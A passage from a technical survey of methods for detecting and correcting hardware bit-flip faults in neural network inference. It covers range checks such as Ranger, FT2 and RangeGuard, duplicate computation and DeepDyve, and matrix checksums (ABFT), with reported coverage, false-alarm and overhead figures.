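Ranger's fault model covers transient faults in the arithmetic circuits and pipeline registers. Chen and colleagues assume that ECC protects the memories, leave out the control logic, and allow one fault per inference. They flipped one random bit in the output of a random operation, mostly in 32-bit fixed-point numbers. They tested each network on ten inputs that it handled correctly without a fault. They excluded the last fully connected layer because its values determine the answer directly and clamping them doesn't help. In VGG-16 that layer holds 0.0047 per cent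 of the values, so duplicating it would add little overhead.

Ranger reduced the average rate of silent data corruption (SDC) across six image classifiers from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent, and it added about 0.5 per cent to the number of arithmetic operations. In tests on two networks that steer a car, it cut the SDC rate of Comma.ai's network from 24.98 to 0.49 per cent, but that of NVIDIA's Dave only from 20.42 to 7.35 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to Dave's final step, an arctangent, which can turn a small error into a large change of angle.

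Chen and colleagues call the relative reduction for the classifiers, 97.05 per cent, "SDC coverage". This is a different quantity from detection coverage, but it does set a minimum for it. If no value leaves its limits, Ranger changes nothing and the output is the same as without it. Every SDC that Ranger prevents must therefore have triggered a check. Others may trigger a check and survive the repair, and a repair may occasionally cause an SDC. With r₀ as the SDC rate without the corrector and r₁ as the rate with it,

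detection coverage ≥ (r₀ − r₁) / r₀

An alarm using the same checks would thus have caught at least 97 per cent of the SDCs in the classifiers. For Dave the minimum is 64 per cent, but the actual share could be much higher, because many of the remaining SDCs may have triggered a check and stayed wrong after clamping. Neither figure shows how often the alarm would go off needlessly.

### Clamping or zeroing

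Geissler and colleagues compared several repairs on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. Zeroing reduced SDCs more than fiftyfold for weight faults and at least 38-fold for activation faults. Clamping did much worse on weight faults, particularly in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A corrupted weight affects a whole feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter), and clamping can set much of that map to the layer's maximum. The network receives a strong signal for a feature that probably isn't in the image.

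Backflip, one of the paper's own methods, uses the size of an out-of-range value to guess the original. In FP32, a value more than 2⁶⁴ times the upper limit can only come from a flip of the top exponent bit, so the original was below 2, and Backflip substitutes zero. For smaller excesses, it substitutes 2 or the limit. Backflip worked about as well as always substituting zero.

Chen and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about zeroing, using fault-free runs. Five of 50,000 validation images produced activations beyond VGG-16's limits, and zeroing those activations made the network misclassify three of the five images. The two results are compatible because zero is a good replacement for a value produced by a fault, while a genuine value that is slightly too large is well approximated by the limit. Zeroing caused only three misclassifications in 50,000 images for VGG-16, but the errors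 increase with the number of genuine values that exceed the limits.

### The detector of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues measured alarms directly. In their design, the host processor checks each layer's results while they wait in the accelerator's global buffer as input for the next layer, so the accelerator doesn't have to stop. They injected 180,000 single bit flips into five hardware components, using three networks and four number formats. Average recall (detection coverage) was 92.5 per cent, and average "precision" was 90.2 per cent.

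That precision is not the usual one. The 2017 paper defines it as

1 − (harmless faults that raise an alarm) / (all faults injected)

Precision is usually the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms. Here, a figure of 90.2 per cent means that 9.8 per cent of all injections were harmless but still raised an alarm. If 2 per cent of injections caused an SDC, the detector would have flagged 1.85 per cent of all injections correctly and 9.8 per cent needlessly, which is a precision of 16 per cent by the usual definition. The 2025 restatement leaves out the "1 −". Read literally, its formula would mean that nine tenths of all injections were harmless but raised an alarm, so the omission is almost certainly a mistake.

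The average recall also doesn't show the large difference between formats. The detector cut the estimated failure rate of the Eyeriss accelerator from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT (96 per cent) in FP32, but only from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT (70 per cent) in FP16.

A likely reason is that flipping the top exponent bit increases a small value far less in FP16 than in FP32. In FP32, the flip turns 0.01 into 3.4 × 10³⁶, far beyond any limit. In FP16, it multiplies the value by only 65,536, giving 655. The upper limit for AlexNet's first layer is 663 before the margin and 729 after it, so a detector there would accept the value.

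Chen and colleagues later rebuilt this detector and measured 99.5 per cent coverage, a false-positive rate above 30 per cent and 74 per cent overhead. The coverage and overhead both look high compared with the other figures for range checks, and results from a rebuilt version may depend heavily on implementation details.

### A recall of 99 per cent, and the reason for it

Geissler and colleagues, who wanted evidence for a safety case, obtained a higher recall in FP32. For the detection figures they injected 100,000 faults of each type into each network, with a new fault for every image and all 32 bits equally likely. (The 500 weight-fault configurations described earlier belong to their comparison of repairs.)

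| Network | Fault in | SDC rate | SDCs due to the top exponent bit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weight | 1.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| | Activation | 1.3% | 96.1% | 100% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16 | Weight | 2.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| | Activation | 1.6% | 39.7% | 100% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | Weight | 2.2% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100% |
| | Activation | 1.3% | 24.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% |

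Precision has its usual meaning here, and recall exceeded 99 per cent in every case but one, weight faults in AlexNet.

The weight results follow almost directly from the number format. In FP32, the top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and nearly all the weights in these networks are close to zero. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, while flipping any other bit leaves its magnitude below 2. A single flip therefore never moves a weight of ordinary size to a value only moderately above 2.

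The highest limit in any of the three networks was about 360. Since the harmful weights are some thirty orders of magnitude larger, a limit of 36 million would have caught nearly all the same faults. One flip in 32, or 3.1 per cent, hits the top exponent bit, so SDC rates of 1.8 to 2.4 per cent mean well over half of those flips changed the label.

Activations vary more. Some already exceed 2, and a flip in a lower exponent bit can make them moderately large, so the top bit accounts for only a quarter of the SDCs from activation faults in AlexNet. Moderately large values often fall outside the limits without changing the label, which lowers precision. Recall stays high because a single wrong activation within the limits rarely changes the label.

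So the 99 per cent figure applies to single bit flips in image classifiers that have small weights and use a number format with eight exponent bits, and other systems may differ in any of these respects.

### Errors that stay within the limits

INT8 removes the gap between normal and faulty values. Engineers commonly choose the scale of an INT8 layer so that the largest activation in the calibration data maps to about 127, the format's maximum. The range check then has the same limits as the format, so no flip in a stored activation can exceed them. These flips can still change the network's output, with a probability between 0.15 and 0.8 per cent in the estimates that Li and colleagues compiled for INT8 networks. An engineer could check the 32-bit running totals before the chip rounds them to eight bits, but that wouldn't detect a flip that occurs after the rounding.

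Chen and colleagues expect Ranger to work with 8-bit values because a harmful fault has to cause a large deviation in any format. They didn't test this, and their argument overlooks that a deviation can be large compared with the correct value and still leave the result within the layer's limits. The narrowest format they tried had 16 bits, 14 of them for the integer part, so it could represent values in the thousands. With that format, Ranger reduced the average SDC rate over all eight networks from 15.11 to 0.93 per cent.

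Li and colleagues left two fixed-point formats out of their evaluation because they expected poor coverage. Both formats have only five integer bits, so no value can exceed 32. Li and colleagues had used one of these formats to model faults in Eyeriss's buffers, because the real chip works with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. In that format, a bit flip in the weight buffer changed the three larger networks' answers in 2.9 to 4.1 per cent of cases. The published recall therefore doesn't cover the format closest to the chip's own.

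The harm from an INT8 weight flip depends on the activation x that the weight multiplies, because an error ΔW in the weight changes the output by x·ΔW. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a study of deliberate bit-flip attacks on language models, traces some catastrophic single flips in the small model OPT-125M to weights that all multiply the same activation channel. That channel reaches about 6, while its neighbours stay within roughly ±0.2. A sign-bit flip that changes a weight from 0.2 to −0.81 therefore shifts the output by about 6 in the outlier channel and by at most about 0.2 in a neighbouring one. A range check is unlikely to detect either shift in a layer where values of 6 occur without a fault.

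Faults can also make values too small. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an exponent flip shrinks a bfloat16 number towards zero, the error is never larger than the original number. A single error of this kind is usually harmless. A whole block of zeros, such as the one from the stuck output-enable wire described earlier, may well be harmful, but a range check would miss it because every value is within the limits.

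RangeGuard handles part of this problem by giving each value its own range. When the memory controller writes a block of data, it labels each value with a short code for its interval, computes check bits from the labels and stores them in the space that normally holds ECC. On reading, it works out the labels again. If a value has moved to another interval, the controller uses the check bits to identify the original interval and substitutes a typical value from it. This can catch a 10 that has become 0.1, which a layer-wide check would accept. RangeGuard ignores errors within an interval by design, and one of Ko and colleagues' example tables puts everything below 2 in the same interval. Like ordinary ECC, it protects only stored numbers.

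### Several wrong bits

Extra flips make detection easier if they hit different values, because each could push another value outside its limits. Chen and colleagues injected two to five flips at once into separate values of two classifiers. Ranger reduced the average SDC rate from 47.55 per cent to 0.87 per cent. By the inequality above, an alarm at those checks would have had at least 98 per cent coverage.

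Faults in memory chips can instead corrupt many neighbouring bits. According to Ko and colleagues, a defective driver circuit in the stacked memory of a data-centre GPU can corrupt 32 bits in a row, or two bfloat16 numbers. If the fault replaces them with random bits, each number's exponent field is equally likely to have any of its 256 values, 131 of which give a magnitude below 16. A check with limits of ±16 would therefore miss a given corrupted number about half the time and both about a quarter of the time. Many of the missed values would be close to zero and fairly harmless, so the check's coverage of SDCs should be better than these rates suggest, but it can't be calculated from Geissler and colleagues' single-flip experiments.

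RangeGuard targets this kind of fault. One version uses 16 check bits for every 256-bit block of data and can repair two completely corrupted 32-bit values per block. With this protection, the language model Llama-3.2-1B kept its accuracy with one bit in a million flipped, whereas most unprotected runs did no better than guessing once the rate reached one in a billion.

### Inputs unlike the calibration data

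The five images in 50,000 that exceeded VGG-16's limits came from the same collection as the images used to set those limits. Used as a detector, the check would have raised one false alarm per 10,000 images, or one every 100 seconds at 100 images a second. A margin like the one Li and colleagues use would reduce false alarms but let slightly larger errors through. The resulting loss of detection is close to zero for weight faults in FP32, because of the gap described above, but may be substantial in narrower formats.

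One can also tighten the limits to exclude some genuine values, as the quantile monitors discussed later do. Chen and colleagues tried this on a retrained version of Dave. When they lowered the limits from the largest recorded value to the 99.9th percentile, the share of injected faults that caused steering errors above 120 degrees fell from 2.23 to 0.27 per cent. The tighter limits also made the network less accurate, with or without a fault. Chen and colleagues describe this loss as marginal, and the average deviation rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose by 41 per cent.

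Activation limits are harder to calibrate for language models because users may ask for anything and the training data are often not public. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) clamped OPT-6.7B's activations to limits recorded on other material, such as tweets, translations and programming exercises, and then gave the model ordinary reading questions. Even without faults, the clamping made between 1.09 and 1.81 per cent of previously correct answers wrong.

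They compare this with SDC rates of 0.92 to 3.03 per cent for unprotected models and call the loss a significant concern. The loss is worse than the comparison suggests, because an SDC rate applies only to the rare answers during which a fault occurs, while badly chosen limits can spoil any answer. A corrector that ruins one answer in a hundred does far more damage than the soft errors it is meant to repair. A detector that used the same limits only to raise an alarm would leave the answers intact but produce many false alarms.

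### Outliers and unchecked layers in language models

Even with suitable calibration data, the upper limit for a language model has to be high, because a few genuine activations are far larger than the rest. In one layer of Vicuna-7B, most values are near zero and a few are in the thousands. The check misses any error that stays below the limit. Sun and colleagues clamp values above the limit to the limit, because setting a genuine outlier to zero could itself make the answer wrong.

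The position of the checks matters more in a transformer than in an image classifier. Ranger checks activation functions, and most of the matrix multiplications in a transformer block don't feed into one. To find out which layers need a check, Sun and colleagues injected faults into all the linear layers of GPT-J-6B while leaving one type at a time unprotected. Leaving out the layers that produce queries and keys, or the first layer of the MLP, gave an SDC rate of 0.29 to 0.38 per cent. Leaving out the value layer, the attention output or the last layer of the MLP gave 0.75 to 1.82 per cent.

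The proposed explanation is that the model shrinks large query and key values when it computes attention, and an activation function does something similar after the first MLP layer. Nothing reduces errors from the other layers before the next matrix multiplication. An engineer can therefore choose which layers to check without injecting any faults, by selecting those whose output reaches the next linear layer without passing through a scaling step or an activation function.

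The tool built on this rule, FT2, also avoids calibration data. It records the limits while the model generates the first token of an answer, doubles them, and clamps activations for later tokens to the doubled limits. The doubling is necessary because a single token is too small a sample to capture the normal range. With the raw limits, the tool clamped normal values, and Qwen2-7B gave more wrong answers to mathematics problems than with no protection.

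Sun and colleagues tested FT2 on seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters and rebuilt three earlier correctors for comparison. They injected single-bit flips, double-bit flips, and flips in exponent bits only, and counted an answer as a silent data corruption (SDC) if its meaning was wrong.

| Corrector | What it checks | Average SDC rate that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Activation functions | 2.83% |
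| Global Clipper | Linear layers in the attention part | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | Outputs of the attention part and the MLP | 0.81% |
| FT2 | Layers selected by the rule above | 0.25% |

FT2 removed 92.92 per cent of the SDCs on average and added 3.42 per cent to the running time. The SDC rate without protection must therefore have been around 3.5 per cent, and Ranger, which had removed 97 per cent of the SDCs in image classifiers, removed only about a fifth of them here. An alarm at FT2's checks would have had a coverage of roughly 93 per cent or more, if it also went off for the NaNs that FT2 replaces with zero. Sun and colleagues measured wrong answers rather than alarms, so they reported no false-alarm rate. Keeping that rate low would probably be harder than achieving high coverage, because outliers also occur without faults.

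FT2 has no limits yet while the model generates the first token, so it can only replace NaNs. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because generating the first token took less than 9 per cent of the running time in their tests, and the SDC rate stayed below 0.5 per cent when they injected faults only during that step. The first token was also often an unimportant word such as "the".

In Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, however, the first token is the answer. FT2 offers hardly any protection for such tasks because it sets its limits while the first token is being generated, and nothing after that token matters. Huang and colleagues propose four remedies, none of which is a range check. To protect the first token, they suggest generating it twice and comparing the results.

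## Duplicate computation and checksums

A range check can't detect a wrong value that falls within the expected range. To detect one, a monitor needs a second result to compare it with. It can repeat the computation, which takes a lot of extra processing, or calculate a sum that the correct result must match.

### Running everything twice

In dual modular redundancy, the system computes everything twice and raises an alarm if the results differ. A third copy allows a majority vote, so the system can also correct the error. According to Tung and colleagues, detection takes twice the original computation in total, and correction takes three times the original.

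Duplication catches nearly any single transient fault, because the fault disturbs one run and leaves the other correct. It doesn't require recorded limits or assumptions about which bit flips, so it would catch an INT8 activation that changed within its normal range, or a correct result stored at the wrong address. If the engineer compares only the final labels or tokens, masked faults raise no alarm. Two independent faults could go undetected only if both runs produced the same wrong output.

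An exact comparison requires both runs to round identically. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, ran 44 test computations repeatedly on one GPU, and the outputs matched to the last bit. But Yamamoto and Matsuura found that grouping requests differently changes the rounding, so the second run has to use the same grouping as the first.

The main drawback is cost. Tesla's driving computer, for example, has two complete chips with duplicate power and control circuits, according to Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*. Duplication also misses any fault that affects both copies in the same way:

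- A permanent defect gives the same wrong answer twice if both runs use it. A multiplier that computes 3 × 4 = 13 will probably do so again. Running the second copy on a different chip avoids this.
- A flipped bit in a stored weight or a shared input reaches both copies, so they agree on a wrong result.
- A disturbance in a shared clock or power supply can hit both copies at once. *SafeLS* (2023), which describes a duplicated processor core, gives the usual remedy, which is to make the copies differ in some way so that a common fault causes different errors. One way is to run the second core slightly behind the first.
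- The comparator can fail. *SYNFI* (2022) analysed the duplicated core in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. An attacker who had already corrupted an instruction address in the main core could suppress the alarm with one more fault, in the error-detection circuit.

Two random faults will seldom coincide as that attacker's did. But a comparator stuck at "equal" could go unnoticed for months before the fault it was supposed to catch occurs. Occasionally feeding it two unequal values would reveal the defect.

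### Duplicating only the vulnerable parts

Since most faults are harmless, engineers can save work by duplicating only the parts of the network where faults do the most damage. HarDNN does this for feature maps. It estimates the vulnerability of a map as

V = (the map's share of all multiply-accumulates) × P(label changes | one activation in the map is wrong)

The second factor comes from fault injection. On average, 30 per cent of the feature maps accounted for 76 per cent of the corrupted outputs. In SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, 30 per cent more computation made it ten times as resilient, which corresponds to a coverage of about 90 per cent. These figures assume that a fault in the arithmetic corrupts a single activation, so they don't apply to corrupted weights or control signals.

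Mahmoud and colleagues chose whole feature maps because an object can appear anywhere in an image. The activation that matters most in one image may be irrelevant in the next, but a feature map that responds to wheels, for example, stays important in every image that contains a wheel.

Selective protection depends on accurately ranking which parts of the network are most vulnerable. *ESupNNet* (2026) points out that a campaign must be statistically accurate to identify the critical layers, and Ruospo and colleagues showed that a single layer may receive very few injections. The ranking can also change with the input. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, trained a small additional network to predict which inputs and components are vulnerable. Adapting the protection to its predictions cut the computational overhead by 42 per cent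 on average.

*Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) instead has a general-purpose processor recheck only the 30 per cent of neurons with the largest multiply-accumulate results, which takes 170 microseconds rather than 530 for all of them. The paper warns that 30 per cent is not a universal threshold. If the selection uses the values that the accelerator has just computed, the processor will not recheck a large activation that a fault has turned into zero.

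### A small network that checks a large one

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li et al., 2020) replaces the second copy with a much smaller network trained for the same task. Both networks classify each image, and if their labels match, the system accepts the label. If they differ, it runs the large network again and accepts the new label, even if that still differs from the small network's.

The extra computation has two parts:

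overhead = c + (1 − a)

where c is the cost of the small network relative to the large one, and a is the share of healthy inputs on which they agree. A bigger checker costs more but causes fewer needless reruns. In one of the paper's examples, a checker with 1 per cent of the large network's size and 80 per cent agreement gives an overhead of 21 per cent. One with 5 per cent of the size and 92 per cent agreement gives 13 per cent, and one with 10 per cent of the size and 94 per cent agreement gives 16 per cent.

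The small network is trained partly on the large network's outputs, including its mistakes. This helps avoid unnecessary reruns, because a disagreement between the two networks triggers a rerun even when the small network is right.

Yu Li and colleagues tested DeepDyve on INT8 image classifiers with random bit flips, and compared it with the range check that subsection "The detector of Li and colleagues" described. This table treats all misclassifications as equally serious:

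| Images | Extra computation for DeepDyve | Coverage of DeepDyve | Coverage of range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of objects) | 9.1% | 75.9% | 9.1% |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 2.6% | 94.9% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 27.4% | 80.8% | 13.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 36.8% | 83.0% | 12.7% |

The last column confirms that range checks are weak in INT8. Another table in the paper gives DeepDyve coverages of 98.2, 74.3 and 78.0 per cent for what seem to be the same last three checkers, so differences of a few points mean little.

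The paper's summary gives a more favourable result, a 90 per cent reduction in risk at about 10 per cent overhead, but that figure depends on which mistakes count. On CIFAR-100, for example, the reduction reaches 90.7 per cent at 9.9 per cent overhead only when the 75 classes with the lowest precision have a weight of zero.

On CIFAR-10, the two networks agree on 91.6 per cent of healthy images, but the checker catches only 75.9 per cent of harmful faults. A likely reason is that faults mostly change the labels of borderline images. Faults most often caused confusion between dogs and cats, which a small network also has difficulty distinguishing.

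DeepDyve also relies on the fault being gone by the second run, which is reasonable for a particle strike in the arithmetic circuits. But a flipped bit in a stored weight persists, so the large network repeats its wrong label and the system accepts it, even though the disagreement had revealed the fault. Reloading the weights before the rerun would solve this.

### Checksums on a matrix product

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984, checks a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

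One can compute the row sums of C by adding the entries in each row of C, or by multiplying A by the column vector of B's row sums, (11, 15).

| | Adding up C | Multiplying A by the row sums of B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 + 22 = 41 | 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 + 50 = 93 | 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 |

In general, if e is a column of ones, the check is

Ce = A(Be)

If a fault flips the bit worth 8 in the entry 22, the entry becomes 30. The first row of C then adds up to 49, but the other calculation still gives 41, so the monitor raises an alarm.

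The same check on the columns gives expected sums of 62 and 72, but the columns of the corrupted C sum to 62 and 80. Only the sums for row 1 and column 2 are wrong, both 8 too high, so the error must be in the entry where they meet, and subtracting 8 corrects it. Two errors in different rows and columns leave four candidate positions. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, injected two faults at a time. Row and column checksums detected every corrupted product but located only 2 of 80 faults.

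The row check adds about 50 million operations to the roughly 69 billion multiply-accumulates needed to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, an increase of about 0.07 per cent. In practice the overhead is larger because the check has to read the matrices from memory. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, measured about 12 per cent with the check built into the multiplication routine. They reported over 200 per cent for duplication, which is more than a second run alone would explain.

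### Errors that leave the checksum intact

Errors within a row can cancel. If a fault flips the bit worth 4 in both entries of the first row, 19 becomes 23 and 22 becomes 18, and the sum is still 41. The column check catches this. Both checks miss errors that add 4 to two diagonally opposite entries and subtract 4 from the other two, but random errors will rarely cancel so exactly.

Checking one sum for the whole matrix is much weaker than checking a sum for each row. Khosla first used a single sum and caught none of 1,800 samples with flips in the sign or mantissa. After switching to row sums, Khosla caught 155 of 200 single sign flips.

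A bigger gap is that the check can miss inputs corrupted before the multiplication. If the first entry of A changes from 1 to 9, the first row of C becomes (59, 70), which sums to 129. The other calculation also uses the faulty A and gives 9 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 129, so the check passes even though both entries in the row are wrong.

The check detects a fault in B only if the row sums of B were computed before the fault. If the first entry of B changes from 5 to 13 and the monitor then adds up the rows, the two sides agree and the monitor misses the fault. If the engineer stored the sums 11 and 15 beforehand, the monitor detects the fault because the first row of C adds up to 49 instead of 41. B usually holds the weights, which don't change during inference, so engineers can store their sums before deployment. The stored sums also let the monitor detect faults in the weights in memory, which duplication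 misses when both computations read the same copy. To detect faults in the stored activations as well, the monitor has to compute their checksum as the previous layer produces them.

Unlike a range check, a checksum can catch the block of zeros produced by a stuck output-enable wire, because the missing values change the sum. But if the same faulty circuit computes both of the sums being compared and returns only zeros, the sums match and the fault goes undetected.

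The method also requires a linear operation. The numbers −3 and 5 add up to 2, but ReLU turns them into 0 and 5, which add up to 5, so the sum before ReLU doesn't determine the sum after it. *Safe Use of Neural Networks* (Redinbo, 2023) extends the method to smooth activation functions by approximating them with a Taylor series, a sum of powers. A simpler solution is to run the nonlinear steps twice, since they take little of the computing time.

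Fast inference software often combines a multiplication with the steps that follow it, so the intermediate result never reaches memory. Fused attention routines, for example, never store the product of queries and keys. A separate program can't verify that product afterwards, so the check must be inside the combined routine.

### Exact checks on integers

Integer addition has no rounding, so the two sides of the check must match exactly. The check therefore needs no threshold, has no false alarms from rounding, and detects a flip in the lowest bit of one result as reliably as one in the highest. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) applied this exact check to INT8 convolutions on NVIDIA GPUs.

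The sums must not overflow. The product of two 8-bit numbers fits in 16 bits, and adding n such products requires up to log₂ n more bits. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in 512 channels adds 4,608 products, so each result needs at most 29 bits and fits in a 32-bit integer. The checksum adds up many of these results, and 64 bits were enough for all the networks Hari and colleagues used.

Hari and colleagues report that the checksum method detected every transient error that would have corrupted the output of a convolution, at an overhead of 6 to 23 per cent. The claim covers only the convolution. In tests with a particle beam, some outputs seem to have changed after the check had finished, and they excluded those from their count of silent corruptions. The exclusion is fair for judging the checksum, but a user would still have received a wrong result.

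### Rounding and the alarm threshold

Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. Just above 256, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258. The two sides of a checksum add the same products in different orders, so they normally differ even on healthy hardware. The monitor must therefore tolerate some difference, and it misses any fault whose effect stays within that tolerance.

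The classical threshold is proportional to Ku, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. Its derivation requires Ku to be at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Ku is about 0.0005 in FP32, 4 in FP16 and 32 in bfloat16, so the threshold doesn't apply in the two shorter formats. Ma and colleagues therefore ran checksums in FP32 when they tested them on faulty production machines.

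Khosla measured the rounding differences instead. The experiment multiplied random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bfloat16 on a healthy Tesla T4, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, 20,000 times. For each row i it recorded

rᵢ = |difference between the two sums| / (|A||B|e)ᵢ

where |A| and |B| are the matrices without their minus signs. Dividing by this total makes rows of different sizes comparable.

Khosla wanted at most one false alarm in a million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 rows, so this means at most one in about four billion rows, but the experiment had produced only 80 million. Khosla therefore fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for rare extremes, to the largest 1 per cent of the differences and extrapolated. This gave a threshold of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶. A second fit, to the largest 0.1 per cent, gave 3.34 × 10⁻⁶.

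The real false-alarm rate may be higher than the target of one in a million. In an earlier pilot with 2,000 healthy multiplications, the largest difference was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, above the threshold. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of exceeding the threshold at least once in 2,000 multiplications would be only 0.2 per cent. A language model with 32 blocks and seven weight matrices in each does 224 multiplications per forward pass, so even the target rate would produce a false alarm about every 4,500 passes. That may be inconvenient, but it is tolerable if the response is to repeat one multiplication.

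With the threshold fixed, Khosla flipped bits in finished products, 200 samples for each kind of flip:

| Bits flipped | Detected with one flip | Detected with four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper half of exponent | 83% | 100% |
| Lower half of exponent | 69% | 98% |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% | 12% |
| Lowest three mantissa bits | 0% | 0% |

The check caught 304 of 400 single exponent flips, or 76 per cent, short of the 90 per cent target Khosla had registered before collecting data. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

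The sizes of the numbers explain most of this. For these matrices the divisor is about 4.2 million, so the two sums must differ by more than 13 to raise an alarm. A typical entry of the product is about 21 in size. A sign flip changes an entry by twice its size, so the check catches it if the entry's size exceeds about 6.6, as roughly three quarters do. An exponent flip that shrinks an entry almost to zero changes the sum by the entry's own size, and the check often misses it. A flip in the lowest three mantissa bits changes an entry by at most 3 per cent, or about 0.7 for a typical entry, which is far below the threshold of 13.

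Single sign flips were about equally visible for every sum length K from 512 to 8,192, although Khosla had expected longer sums to hide faults better. This is because the entries grow along with the rounding errors. Longer rows do make faults harder to detect, since each entry brings its own rounding error. When Gao and colleagues tested sums of 4,096 products on one kind of random data, they caught 40 per cent of flips in the third-lowest exponent bit with rows of 256 entries, and none with rows of 4,096.

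Gao and colleagues published a way to compute a principled threshold for bfloat16 eight months before Khosla wrote that engineers had none. Their method uses the mean, minimum and maximum of each matrix row and a rounding factor measured once for each type of chip. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 30 in a million, so it doesn't establish Khosla's target. The threshold is also cautious, at 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference in bfloat16.

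Gao and colleagues report detecting all flips in the four highest exponent bits, which looks much better than Khosla's 83 per cent. The gap isn't easily explained by flip direction or row length. Gao and colleagues state that they injected flips in both directions, including flips from 1 to 0, which are harder to catch because they shrink a number. Their main test used rows of 256 entries, but they also report full detection of flips in the highest exponent bits with rows of 4,096, the length Khosla used.

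Khosla's results come from random matrices on one type of GPU, so the threshold shouldn't be applied to other hardware. The tests also flipped bits only in the finished matrix product, not in the inputs or running totals.

### Checking before the result is rounded

GPUs usually add up bfloat16 products in FP32 and round only the final total. According to Gao and colleagues, a check on the unrounded total is about 1,000 times finer than one on the rounded total. However, the check has to run inside the multiplication routine, and chip makers often don't publish the code for their fastest routines.

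Napolean and colleagues avoid this by having the routine return an FP32 result, which they check before rounding. On an H100, a newer NVIDIA GPU, the check took between 25 and 225 per cent as long as the multiplication. This percentage was lowest for the largest matrices. For the smallest ones, repeating the multiplication could be faster than checking it.

They also flipped high exponent bits in running totals partway through a multiplication. An early flip changes a total that is still small, and the remaining correct terms are then added to it. The smallest resulting errors were 2 to 9 per cent of a typical entry. The FP32 check detected nearly all of these faults, but a threshold like Khosla's, at more than half a typical entry, would miss the small ones. Testing a checksum with flips in finished products can therefore overstate how well it detects faults.

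### Ignoring harmless errors on purpose

Integer checksums can detect every small error, but responding to all of them may waste time. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical form of ABFT for language models on accelerators that run at reduced voltage. Lower voltage saves energy but causes frequent timing errors, so repeating every faulty multiplication would use up much of the energy saved.

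Xie and colleagues first kept the total size of the injected errors fixed and varied how it was spread, from a few large errors to many small ones. The layers that produce queries and keys tolerated both extremes and did worst with a moderate number of medium-sized errors. The attention output and the last layer of the MLP tolerated only many small errors. They attribute this to the normalisation that follows these two layers, where one huge value distorts all the others for that token.

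The monitor compares the checksums column by column and adds up the differences to get a total deviation, D. It then calculates a size limit:

limit = b − (a − 1) log₂ D

It counts the columns whose difference exceeds this limit, and repeats the multiplication only if the count is above a second threshold. The constants come from injection experiments, and Xie and colleagues chose them to allow perplexity to rise by 0.3 or accuracy to fall by half a percentage point. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

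With errors in the key layer of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the method reduced the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29. This is just within the limit used to choose the method's constants, so it is mainly evidence that the tuning worked. The circuit added 1.4 per cent to the chip's area and 1.8 per cent to its power.

This approach suits a chip that makes many small errors by design. It is less suitable for rare faults, because in the tolerant layers the monitor ignores even a large error if it affects too few columns. An average loss of half a percentage point can also include individual answers that are completely wrong. When a model serves a single user, it generates tokens with matrix-vector products, which usually run on other circuits that this monitor doesn't check.

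### Whether a missed low-mantissa flip matters

Khosla's 76 per cent is the share of all exponent flips that were detected. Detection coverage counts only faults that change the output, and Khosla ran no network, so the experiment can't measure coverage. It could well be higher than 76 per cent, because many of the missed flips shrink one ordinary entry towards zero, which networks usually tolerate, while flips that make an entry enormous are easy to catch.

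By the same reasoning, missing all 600 low-mantissa samples may matter little. Geissler and colleagues saw no silent corruption from mantissa flips in image classifiers, and Xie and colleagues found that low-bit errors had negligible effects in language models. Much larger errors can also do little damage. Napolean and colleagues injected 2,048 flips into the language model Llama-2-7B, each multiplying an entry by 256, and perplexity rose only from 7.46 to 7.70.

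Under the strict token rule, however, some low-mantissa flips would count as misses, because their effect is similar to that of the rounding differences that reworded some answers in Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiment. Few of these flips would make an answer wrong.

Small errors matter more to an operator looking for defective chips, because a chip that gets a low bit wrong may later get a high bit wrong with other data. Napolean and colleagues record the position and size of each error they locate, since a defect may keep causing errors in the same position. They calculate that if 18 faults hit a matrix of about a million entries at random, the chance of any two hitting the same entry is about 0.015 per cent. A repeated position is therefore strong evidence of a defect, even if none of the errors changed an answer.

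## Monitors that look for unusual activation patterns

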